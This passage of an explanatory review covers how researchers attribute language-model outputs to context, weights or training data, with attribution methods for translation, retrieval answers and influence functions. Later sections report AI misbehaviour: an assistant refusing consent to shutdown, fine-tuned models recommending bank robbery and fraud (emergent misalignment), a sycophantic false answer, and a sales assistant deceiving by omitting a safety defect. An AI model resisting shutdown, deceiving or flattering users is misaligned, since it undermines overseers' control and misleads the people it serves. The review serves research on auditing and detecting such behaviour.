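When each document gave a person's details only once, the model learned to recall them but not to read new people's details from a context. When documents repeated the details in different words, it learned both skills, but it always answered from the context when the context contradicted its weights. The researchers then altered 1% of the details in the earlier paragraphs so that they disagreed with the later ones. As training went on, the model came to answer mainly from its weights when the two conflicted.

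But the model also became worse at using a context about people it had never seen. By the end of training, its accuracy on them was only 31.5%, compared with 84.0% when some people appeared in the training data far more often than others, as in real text. With that uneven data, the model tended to answer from its weights about the most common people and from the context about the rarest.

The model could sometimes recall the right detail about the rare people on its own, but it still followed the context when the two conflicted. Because the researchers controlled everything the model had learned, this is strong evidence that passing a recall test doesn't show which source a model will use.

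Later training can also shift the balance, but the direction varies by model. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, averaged over six kinds of fact, memorised answers were 12.7 percentage points less common in the finished Qwen3 models than in their base versions. For Ministral-3, they were 20.9 points more common in the Instruct versions than in the base versions.

### When context and memory agree

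The source of an answer is easier to identify when the model's weights and its input conflict, because they lead to different words and researchers can tell from the answer which one the model used. If both lead to "Paris", researchers have to look inside the model. Agreement is probably the more important case in practice. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* reports that conflicts are rare in documents retrieved for real claims, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject their context.

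Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, show mathematically why a common way of looking inside fails. Earlier work described the choice between context and memory as a position along a single direction in the model's activations. Let c be the context's contribution and p the contribution of parametric knowledge. A measurement along one direction gives a single number,

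reading = a × c + b × p,

where a and b depend on the direction. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −0.6. The reading is 1 if c = 2 and p = 1, but it is also 1 if c = 5 and p = 5. Infinitely many other combinations give the same reading. One number can indicate which source is ahead, which is enough for a conflict, but it can't show how much each source contributed when both did.

Islam and colleagues therefore used two perpendicular directions, one for context and one for memory. They found these directions by instructing models to use only the context, to ignore it or to consider it, and then swapping activations between the runs. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answers lay closer to the context direction when the two sources conflicted and closer to the memory direction when they agreed.

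The result for agreement conflicts with that of Brink and colleagues, who attributed 87.1% of answers to context. The studies used different questions, one drawing on facts from Wikipedia and the other largely on common sense. But neither study could verify its labels when both sources led to the same answer, so it is unclear whether the models behaved differently or one of the methods was wrong.

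Two directions solve the mathematical problem only if they correspond to the two sources. In one check with no context, the context score was still 0.24, compared with 0.82 for memory. In a set of answers that people had labelled for unsupported content, memory's average share was only slightly higher for the hallucinated answers (0.54) than for the others (0.51). Changing the activations along both directions did reduce the number of answers that another model judged hallucinated, from 243 to 193 out of 450, which suggests that the directions influence the output. Islam and colleagues accept that the directions don't completely explain hallucination.

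A direction can also contain information about a choice without having much effect on it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, varied how authoritative a false claim sounded, for example by presenting the claim that grass is purple as either definite or an unverified rumour. Using prompts where context and memory agreed, they learned the direction that distinguished the two wordings. On prompts where context and memory conflicted, they then swapped the model's values along that direction between the two wordings, across several layers. The swap reproduced 68% of the wording's effect on which source the model followed in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Random directions had almost no effect.

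This is good evidence that a direction learned from cases where the sources agree can affect which one the model follows when they conflict, but the effect did not transfer well between subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from the same kind of question reproduced 57% of the effect, while one learned from questions about colours reproduced only 9%. For facts about states and countries, a direction learned from one subject separated the two wordings of the other almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. Yet changing the activations along that direction in any single layer barely affected which source the model followed. The accuracy of a probe such as the one trained on AttriWiki is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the signal the probe detects.

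## General-purpose models that translate or answer from documents

A general-purpose model receives its instructions, examples and documents as one sequence. If the sentence to be translated contributes little to a word in the translation, the word may have come from another part of the prompt. A low source contribution is therefore weaker evidence that the model added the word itself than it was in an encoder-decoder, where the only other input was the prefix.

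### Translation with examples in the prompt

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to Llama-2 7B and Tower 7B. Tower is a Llama-2 model trained further on multilingual text, a third of it sentences paired with their translations. Each prompt contained five example translations, followed by the sentence to translate. The researchers added up the contributions within each part of the prompt and averaged them over the output. They did this for more than 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German and between English and Russian.

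In one German-English case, Tower repeated the translation from the first example in its prompt word for word instead of translating the source sentence. The source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the first example, and the example's contribution rose steeply as the output went on. Llama-2 translated the same sentence correctly. The low source contribution was a good reason to flag Tower's translation, but not to conclude that Tower had invented it or recalled it from training, because every word was in the prompt.

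Zaranis and colleagues tested whether the source contribution could detect translations that were fully detached from their source. They used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to identify such translations, and only three combinations of model and translation direction had more than five.

| Model and direction | Detached translations | AUC of low source contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower, German to English | 11 | 0.973 |
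| Tower, English to Russian | 10 | 0.887 |
| Llama-2, English to Russian | 23 | 0.523 |

With 10 cases, a single one can change the AUC by up to 0.1, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference between the models is interesting. Tower's detached translations were usually copies of an example. Llama-2's were not, and source contribution detected them barely better than guessing. The method worked when the content obviously came from elsewhere in the prompt but failed when it had no obvious origin there, and an auditor would most want to explain those failed cases.

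Examples near the start of the prompt also contributed more than later ones. In the models not trained on sentence pairs, the first example contributed the most of the five in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Part of this bias may come from the method. In a decoder-only model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose there are three words, and each position takes equal contributions from every position available to it. After one layer, each word contributes a third of the final position. After two layers, the first word contributes 61%, the second 28% and the third 11%, even though the network gives no word extra weight.

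Position explains only part of the bias. When Zaranis and colleagues replaced the last example with the test sentence and its translation, the bias shrank considerably, especially in Tower. A task description at the start of the prompt also contributed little, but it was short, and the totals are sums over words. It therefore seems safer to compare an example's contribution with what is normal for its position than with the contributions of the other examples.

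### Additions that help the reader

General-purpose models also add small details to translations that are otherwise faithful. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, which examines translations in a commercial setting, gives an example in which the English source mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. The added detail may well be correct, but it could be politically sensitive.

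Other additions were useful. A model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" for Italian readers, and another translation turned "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop. Human translators do this too, and call it explicitation. As with "Jean-Claude Juncker", the source prompted the addition, but the detail came from the model's own knowledge. An auditor who knows where a detail came from still has to judge whether it belongs in the translation.

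The researchers looked for small additions with a tool that flags two or more consecutive output words with no counterpart in the source. On 197 English-Italian translations, it found 17 of the 22 that contained additions and missed five one-word additions. It also flagged 59 other translations, only three of them because of explicitation. The rest were flagged because of alignment errors and ordinary differences between languages, such as the three Italian words that translated "get". Better alignment should remove many of these false alarms, but the tool would still flag "New South Wales".

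Some of the detached outputs were refusals. One model, given a sentence containing obscenities, apologised and offered to translate a politer version. The obscenities presumably triggered this reply, so the reply depended on the source even though nothing in the source supported its content.

### Attention to the documents or to the answer

When a model answers from retrieved documents, the documents serve as the source, as the source sentence does in translation. Researchers often test detectors on *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses in which annotators marked unsupported words. The responses include answers, news summaries and descriptions of structured data.

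Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, start from the idea that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends to its own output instead of the context. For each attention head and each new word, they calculate

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)),

where A(context) is the average attention weight on a word of the context and A(new) is the average on a word that the model has already written.

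The ratio compares average attention per word, so it differs from the share of attention that goes to the context. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a context of 1,000 words and the other 40% to 20 words of output. The averages are 0.0006 and 0.02, so the ratio is about 0.03. If the output grows to 200 words and the split stays the same, the ratio rises to 0.23.

Chuang and colleagues therefore feed the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2 7B into a linear classifier rather than interpreting single ratios. They trained it on news summaries and answers that GPT-4o had labelled. A classifier trained on answers had an AUC of 0.853 on summaries, and one trained on summaries had 0.820 on answers. These tests used passages that were entirely supported or entirely unsupported. On fixed stretches of eight words, both figures fell to about 0.66.

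The classifier's weights complicate the original idea, because more attention to the context predicted accurate text for some heads, while more attention to the model's own output predicted it for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group helps keep the answer consistent with itself. Classifiers restricted to either group did worse than one that used the strongest heads from both.

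The ratio can still be useful. When the software generated eight candidates for each stretch of a summary and kept the one the classifier rated best, the share of accurate summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. But attention can't show what the model contributed from its weights. The "context" may also include more than the documents. *LEMON* (2026), which uses the same ratios to monitor new models, averages over the whole prompt, including the instructions.

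### Copying heads and feed-forward layers

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *ReDeEP*, measure the model's side separately. They rely on earlier evidence that certain attention heads copy information from one position to another, while feed-forward layers store facts. Their method gives each response two kinds of score:

- The external context score belongs to an attention head. It takes the 10% of document words that receive the most attention, averages their final vectors and measures how similar the result is to the vector at the position being processed.
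- The parametric knowledge score belongs to a feed-forward layer. It converts the vectors before and after that layer into next-word probabilities and measures how much the two sets differ.

The conversion in the second score uses a technique called the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the network's final one. The detector then averages the scores over the words of the response and combines them:

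hallucination score = α × (knowledge scores of selected layers) − β × (context scores of selected heads)

Both α and β are positive. In Llama-2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had lower context scores for hallucinated responses than for truthful ones, and the heads with the clearest differences tended to be copying heads. Later feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores when the model hallucinated.

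Sun and colleagues also intervened while the model processed truthful responses, adding noise to the attention of copying heads and, separately, amplifying the later feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the probability of those responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers. This shows that these heads and layers matter for truthful output, but it does not show that stored facts produced the false output.

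The name "parametric knowledge score" seems doubtful, because the score was lower for truthful responses to questions the model could answer from memory than for hallucinations on questions it couldn't. Since the model couldn't recall the right answer in the second group, a high score there may reflect a wrong association, a guess, or just a prediction that changed late in the network. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies. *FACTUM* (2026) makes the stronger objection that the logit lens is an unreliable guide to the network's intermediate state.

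Reducing the influence of the feed-forward layers and strengthening the copying heads improved the output somewhat. Across three Llama models, GPT-4o rated the altered model's response better than the original's in 155 to 170 of 450 cases, worse in 97 to 112, and equal in the rest.

### Seven sources for each word

Token Probability Attribution (TPA) extends the two-way split to seven sources (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *TPA*, 2025; published at ACL in 2026). Four are parts of the text: the question, the retrieved documents, the earlier output and the current word, which is the last word the model has read. The other three are parts of the network: the feed-forward layers, the final normalisation and the initial embedding, which is the current word's vector before any layer has changed it.

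The method starts with a function Φ that converts a vector into a probability for the word the model eventually wrote. Each component's contribution is the change in Φ from just before that component to just after it. For a network with L layers,

P(word) = ΔP(embedding) + Σ [ΔP(attention in layer l) + ΔP(feed-forward in layer l)] + ΔP(final normalisation),

where the sum runs from layer 1 to layer L. The proof is short. Every intermediate reading appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the final probability remains. Here is an example with two layers and invented readings:

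| Reading taken after | Probability of the word | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial embedding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer 1 attention | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Layer 1 feed-forward | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Layer 2 attention | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Layer 2 feed-forward | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Final normalisation | 0.80 | +0.35 |

Attention contributes 0.30, the feed-forward layers 0.15 and the final normalisation 0.35, for a total of 0.80. TPA then divides the attention contribution among the heads and, within each head, among the four kinds of text according to attention weights. If every head gave half its attention to the documents, a fifth each to the question and the earlier output, and a tenth to the current word, the documents would receive 0.15, the question and the earlier output 0.06 each, and the current word 0.03.

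The total is exact, but several of the ways TPA divides it are conventions. TPA weights each head by the exponential of its effect on the word's logit, so every weight is positive. If one head raises the logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the head that lowers it still gets 12% of the credit for any rise in probability. TPA also splits credit among kinds of text using raw attention weights, which have the faults that led Ferrando and colleagues to design ALTI.

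The order of the components also affects how much credit each one gets. In the Paris example, if attention to the passage first raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.97, a later feed-forward layer holding the same fact would get almost no credit. Unlike the Shapley value, TPA uses only the order in which the network runs.

A large share for the final normalisation need not mean that it supplied any content. Φ reads the intermediate vectors without that normalisation, so any difference the normalisation makes to the reading counts towards its share.

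TPA therefore mainly adds detail to a two-way split. It separates the documents from the question, which matters when a user's question contains a false claim that the answer repeats. It also assigns shares to parts of the network, which ALTI+ and relevance propagation do not. However, the feed-forward share doesn't measure recalled facts, because feed-forward layers also process what attention has brought in from the documents.

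### Test data and scores

Lu and colleagues average the seven contributions separately for nouns, verbs, numerals and other parts of speech, because a large feed-forward share may be normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. With 18 categories, this gives 126 values per response. They train an ensemble of decision-tree classifiers on labelled responses to detect hallucination from these values.

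The table shows AUCs on RAGTruth. NoVo is a detector that uses the size of the outputs of selected attention heads.

| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.729 | not tested |
| NoVo | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| TPA | 0.787 | 0.868 | 0.821 | 0.910 |

TPA's advantage was clear on Mistral, small on the Llama-2 models and absent on Llama-3. On Dolly, a much smaller collection with 100 responses per model, TPA had lower AUCs than Sun and colleagues reported for ReDeEP, with 0.713 against 0.795 on Llama-2 7B and 0.816 against 0.842 on Llama-2 13B. The TPA paper's table lists 0.514 and 0.584 for ReDeEP because its column for the older methods contains correlation coefficients instead of AUCs.

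The extra sources helped the classifier. Leaving out the final normalisation lowered the F1 score on Llama-3 8B by 5.83%. But the same signal could have opposite meanings in different models, as a large contribution from the normalisation to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama-2 7B and accuracy in Llama-2 13B. A small contribution from the documents to nouns suggested hallucination in Llama-2, while prepositions mattered more for Llama-3.

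These reversals make it hard to treat the contributions as a causal explanation that holds across models. An auditor would need labelled examples from each model and access to its internals.

Researchers have also extended relevance propagation from translation to answering from documents. *LRP4RAG* (2024) detects hallucinations using the relevance that flows from an answer back to its context. The method did worse on Llama 13B than on Llama 7B, and the paper concludes that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect. ReDeEP and TPA showed the opposite pattern on RAGTruth, so the difficulty may come more from the method than from model size.

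### Unsupported text and where it came from

The labels in these datasets record only whether the documents support the text. They don't show whether an unsupported word came from the weights, the question, the earlier output or a misreading of the documents. A classifier can therefore predict the labels well even if the contribution estimates it uses are wrong about where words came from, as long as those estimates correlate with hallucination.

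Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, introduced TRIVIA+, a test set with more detailed labels, in which annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. These labels still describe relations between two texts. They also found that asking a language model to judge an answer was competitive with using specialised detectors. This method doesn't require access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer.

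*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) includes an example in which the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers with the correct year, 1998. The date probably came from the model's stored knowledge, but a label can't confirm this because it would record only that the answer contradicts the context.

How well a detector works also depends on what knowledge the model can draw on. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that its detector had an AUC of 0.938 when the document contradicted what the model had learned, and 0.693 when there was no document. The detector was trained on answers given with documents, and only part of what it learned carried over to answers from memory.

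Tests on artificial errors can be misleading here too. Chen and colleagues report that a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.6% on a collection in which a model was told to invent falsehoods, but only 66% to 69% on two collections of natural errors.

To establish where a model's answers come from, researchers need cases where the source is known. The probes for memory and context had such cases for simple names, but not for facts that both could supply. Without a similar test, a high feed-forward share is at most a reason to investigate an answer further.

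### Tracing an error through several steps

Many systems now work in stages, for example by summarising the chapters of a book and then summarising the summaries. An error in one stage becomes input to the next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search repeatedly, warns that such errors can reinforce themselves. The final model may then copy its input faithfully, with a high source contribution, and still state something the book doesn't support.

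Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, trace such errors by comparing texts, without using the model's internals. The system must save every intermediate text and record which texts went into each one. VeriTrail then works backwards:

1. It splits the final output into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model selects relevant sentences from the texts that the last step used as input.
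3. A language model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim, does not fully support it or is inconclusive.
4. If the evidence supports the claim or is inconclusive, VeriTrail moves to the inputs of the texts that provided it. If not, it moves to the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
5. It stops when it has traced the claim to the original documents, when it runs out of texts to check or after a set number of consecutive failures.

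Suppose the final summary of a book says that Anna sold her house. The summary of the book's second part also says so, but the chapters and their summaries don't. VeriTrail reports that the error probably arose when the model wrote the part summary, because that is the earliest text to support the claim.

Checking the final claim against each intermediate text separately would often fail. One text may mention an acquisition, another a second acquisition and a third the strategy behind them, so only the three together support a claim that covers them all. Separate checks could also take a lot of computation, since one process in the study produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts.

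Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Method | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after three failures | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Retrieving similar passages, then one verdict | 69.6% | 75.1% |
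| Gemini 1.5 Pro with all the documents | 61.1% | 49.8% |

For the books, stopping after one failure caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but only 44.1% of the flags were right. Waiting for three failures caught 70.8%, with 75.6% of the flags right. Waiting for three suits a reader with little time to check flags, while stopping after one may be better if missing an error would be serious.

These scores measure how well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims in the final output. The human labels cover only claims in the final output, so they can't be used to check whether VeriTrail found the stage where an unsupported claim was introduced. Knowing that stage wouldn't establish the cause either, since the model could have misread a chapter, combined two characters or added something it had learned about the book in training.

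## Tracing unprompted harmful answers to training data

If nothing in the input accounts for a harmful answer, the model must have learned to produce it in training, and an auditor may want to know from which data. Translation researchers could test this by changing the data and retraining, because their models were small. Researchers who study large language models mostly have to estimate the result of retraining, and some have checked their estimates on harmful behaviour they deliberately trained into a model.

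### Memorised sentences and mismatched pairs

Raunak and colleagues measured memorisation by training ten German-English models, each on about 101,000 sentence pairs chosen at random from 160,000. A pair's memorisation value is how well the models that trained on it translate it, minus how well the others do. A high value means a model can't learn the translation from other examples.

They then inserted each of 30 common words, one at a time, at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences. Of these sentences, 51 produced a hallucination with at least one of the words, compared with only one of 100 random sentences. When they counted only an exact match with the human translation as success, the gap narrowed to 8 sentences against 4.

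Raunak and colleagues also produced hallucinations without altering the input, by adding 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data. In one version, 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times, each time with a different, unrelated German sentence. This model hallucinated on 9 of 21 unseen German test sentences, and 8 of its translations were exact copies of English training sentences. In another version, 21 German sentences each appeared with 1,000 unrelated English ones, and the model produced senseless repetition when translating 16 of the 21. A model trained without the added pairs hallucinated on none.

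The same pairs had weaker effects on English-German models, and 21 test sentences is a small number. Still, the experiment shows that particular faults in the data can cause particular kinds of hallucination. Ordinary quality scores barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the damage.

Such errors can also spread between models, so an invented sentence may come from another model's mistakes. Developers retranslate training sets to produce data for new models. When the model that copied sentences retranslated the original training set, an automatic count of likely hallucinations rose from 41 to 688, compared with 120 for a model trained on clean data.

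### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight. For a training example z and a quantity f, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer,

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, L(z, θ) is its loss on the example, and ∇ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. The example pushes the weights in the direction of the loss's negative gradient. The gradient of f shows how the answer's log-probability changes as each weight changes.

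H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Where the curvature is high, moving a weight quickly makes the model worse on other examples, so the same push moves that weight less. Multiplying a push by the inverse Hessian gives the resulting change in the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and f responds equally to both. Example A pushes the first weight by 1 and example B pushes the second by 0.5. A moves its weight by 1/10 = 0.1 and B moves its weight by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so B has 50 times as much influence as A, even though A's push is twice as large.

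The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked with a model of that size by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two small matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, but the small matrices have about a million each. Inverting them separately gives the inverse of the product.

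Grosse and colleagues used this method to study a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts merely shared short phrases with the reply. They concluded that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. However, the calculation covered only the pretrained model, including just some of its layers and a fraction of its data, so it can't show what the assistant's later training contributed.

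The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which is rarely true of neural networks. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without it.

### How well the estimates work

Results since 2023 have been mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, found that no method was best at every task and that simpler techniques were sometimes good enough.

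Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) ran the clearest test on pretraining. They trained GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They kept the test questions that only the model with the full data got right, then checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names.

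The low figure for facts is partly due to the method's failures, but it may also reflect how models learn. In the model trained on Wikipedia, removing the sentences about each fact lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filters may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from related facts. Many correct answers may therefore not come from any single document that an auditor could find.

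*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) traces the effect of an example's weight through every step of training instead of using an approximate Hessian. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this method predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly. But it requires access to the whole training process, and Sindlinger and colleagues did not use it because it scales poorly to many test questions.

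### Searching for the same words

Searching the training data for the words of the output is much easier. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of training tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an output that appear verbatim in the data and ranks the documents that contain them.

A match shows that the words were available to the model in training, but not that the model learned them from that document. Other documents may contain the same words, and the model might have produced a common phrase without any of them. Influence scores have faults, but they do estimate a document's effect. The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because small changes break up verbatim stretches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well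 on stretches of 7 tokens but fell far behind another method on stretches longer than 15.

### Harmful answers from narrow training

Emergent misalignment provides a test case in which researchers know which training caused the harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

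In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models did not become misaligned when the same training requests were paired with correct answers.

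*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recounts another control, in which the training requests explained that the insecure code was for educational purposes. The effect disappeared, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

The rates vary widely. The table combines a code experiment from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) with advice experiments from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). In the advice experiments, another language model scored 240 answers from each model for alignment and coherence.

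| Model | Harmful training data | Misaligned answers | After matched good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bad legal advice | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bad medical advice | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Bad medical advice | 35.0% | 0.0% |

Some researchers doubt that such figures measure a stable change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect may partly come from artefacts of the datasets and the evaluation. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones, although neither dataset contained anything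 malicious. These objections are stronger against the low rates for insecure code than against the rates for bad advice, which reach 35% while the controls stay near zero.

### From the behaviour to individual examples

A search for matching words would be of little use here, because advice on car maintenance need not mention bank robbery. Paulo and colleagues tried influence scores instead. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing them:

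| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores therefore partly reflected which examples caused the misalignment, but no small group of examples was responsible for it. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, so the examples can largely substitute for one another. Repeated passages in an input can also substitute for one another, which makes their influence hard to detect when researchers remove parts one at a time. Paulo and colleagues also couldn't explain why some examples were more influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by these qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence score.

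Standard influence scores can also select training examples related to the wrong part of an answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, studied a reply that recommended a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The highest-scoring training examples were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced f in the formula with the model's activation along a direction that represents "evil". The highest-scoring examples were then about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

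On four datasets that were half harmful and half benign, removing the examples this method ranked highest reduced the "evil" trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence scores. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction was 20 times as fast, but it sometimes failed when the harmful examples were mistakes in mathematics, a subject far from the test questions.

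### From the behaviour to internal features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations, which they expressed as 2.1 million features using a sparse autoencoder. They compared these features before and after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 that had increased most. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

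A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), reported that harmful fine-tuning also weakens features linked to the model's usual manner as an assistant. Restoring one of these features reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such characters in pretraining and that bad advice makes it more likely to adopt one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support, since a model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. If this account is right, the harmful answers come from both the pretraining text that supplied the character and the fine-tuning data that triggered the behaviour. A method that examines only the fine-tuning data would miss the contribution of pretraining.

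The toxic persona's activation also gave an early warning of misalignment. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment tests still showed 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples when the training data was health advice, and at 75% when it was code. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was easy because they already knew what behaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short, narrow round of training.

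### Working without the training data

Most auditors outside a company have neither its training data nor the earlier versions of its model. Without the data, they can't compute influence scores for the training examples, search them for matching words or retrain without them. Scores from a different model are a poor substitute. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering OLMo's data by other models' scores changed its behaviour less than filtering by its own scores did, and for career and educational advice some models' scores were negatively correlated.

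An auditor who has the weights can search a public collection of text instead. Vetter and colleagues took 23 features that caused misalignment in four open-weight models and searched a million web pages for the documents that activated those features most. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This shows what kind of text the features respond to, but the researchers didn't know whether the models had trained on any of these pages.

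They then fine-tuned models on the pages they had found, after tidying the text and adding a suitable question to each. At most 4.58% of the answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the misalignment rate for Gemma 3 rose to 10.42%, with fewer than 10% incoherent, compared with 3.96% misaligned for questions and answers based on random pages. Both the content of the pages and the form in which it was presented therefore affected the rate. These results don't show that the pages created the features. Testing that would require pretraining a model without such text, which the researchers didn't have enough computing power to do.

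An auditor with access only to a chat interface can do still less. They could fine-tune another model on a suspected type of data and see whether it gives similar answers. If it did, that would show that such data can cause the behaviour, but not that it did so in the audited model, because insecure code, bad car advice and other narrow datasets can all lead to malicious answers. The answers do contain some clues, since Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. To find out which data was responsible, the auditor would probably have to ask the developer to retrain the model without the suspected examples and report the result.

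## Experiments on deception that no prompt asks for

In the emergent-misalignment experiments, researchers caused the harmful answers by training models on bad examples. Other researchers have looked for deception in models that nobody trained or told to deceive. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) define deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This definition depends on the model's aims and beliefs, and source attribution measures neither.

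Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The model correctly answers Intel, but it answers AMD when the user first mentions being a loyal AMD customer. Deleting the remark would restore the correct answer, so the false answer depends heavily on the input. The correct answer came from memory and depends on little besides the question, so an auditor who treated low dependence as the warning sign would suspect it instead of the false one.

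A model can also deceive using only true statements. Suppose a sales assistant has a product sheet that lists five strengths and a safety defect, and a customer asks whether the product is safe. If the assistant replies with the five strengths, the sheet supports every word of the answer, and the answer depends on the sheet. The answer deceives by omitting the defect, but attribution methods score only the words a model wrote.

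### Puzzles with a missing link

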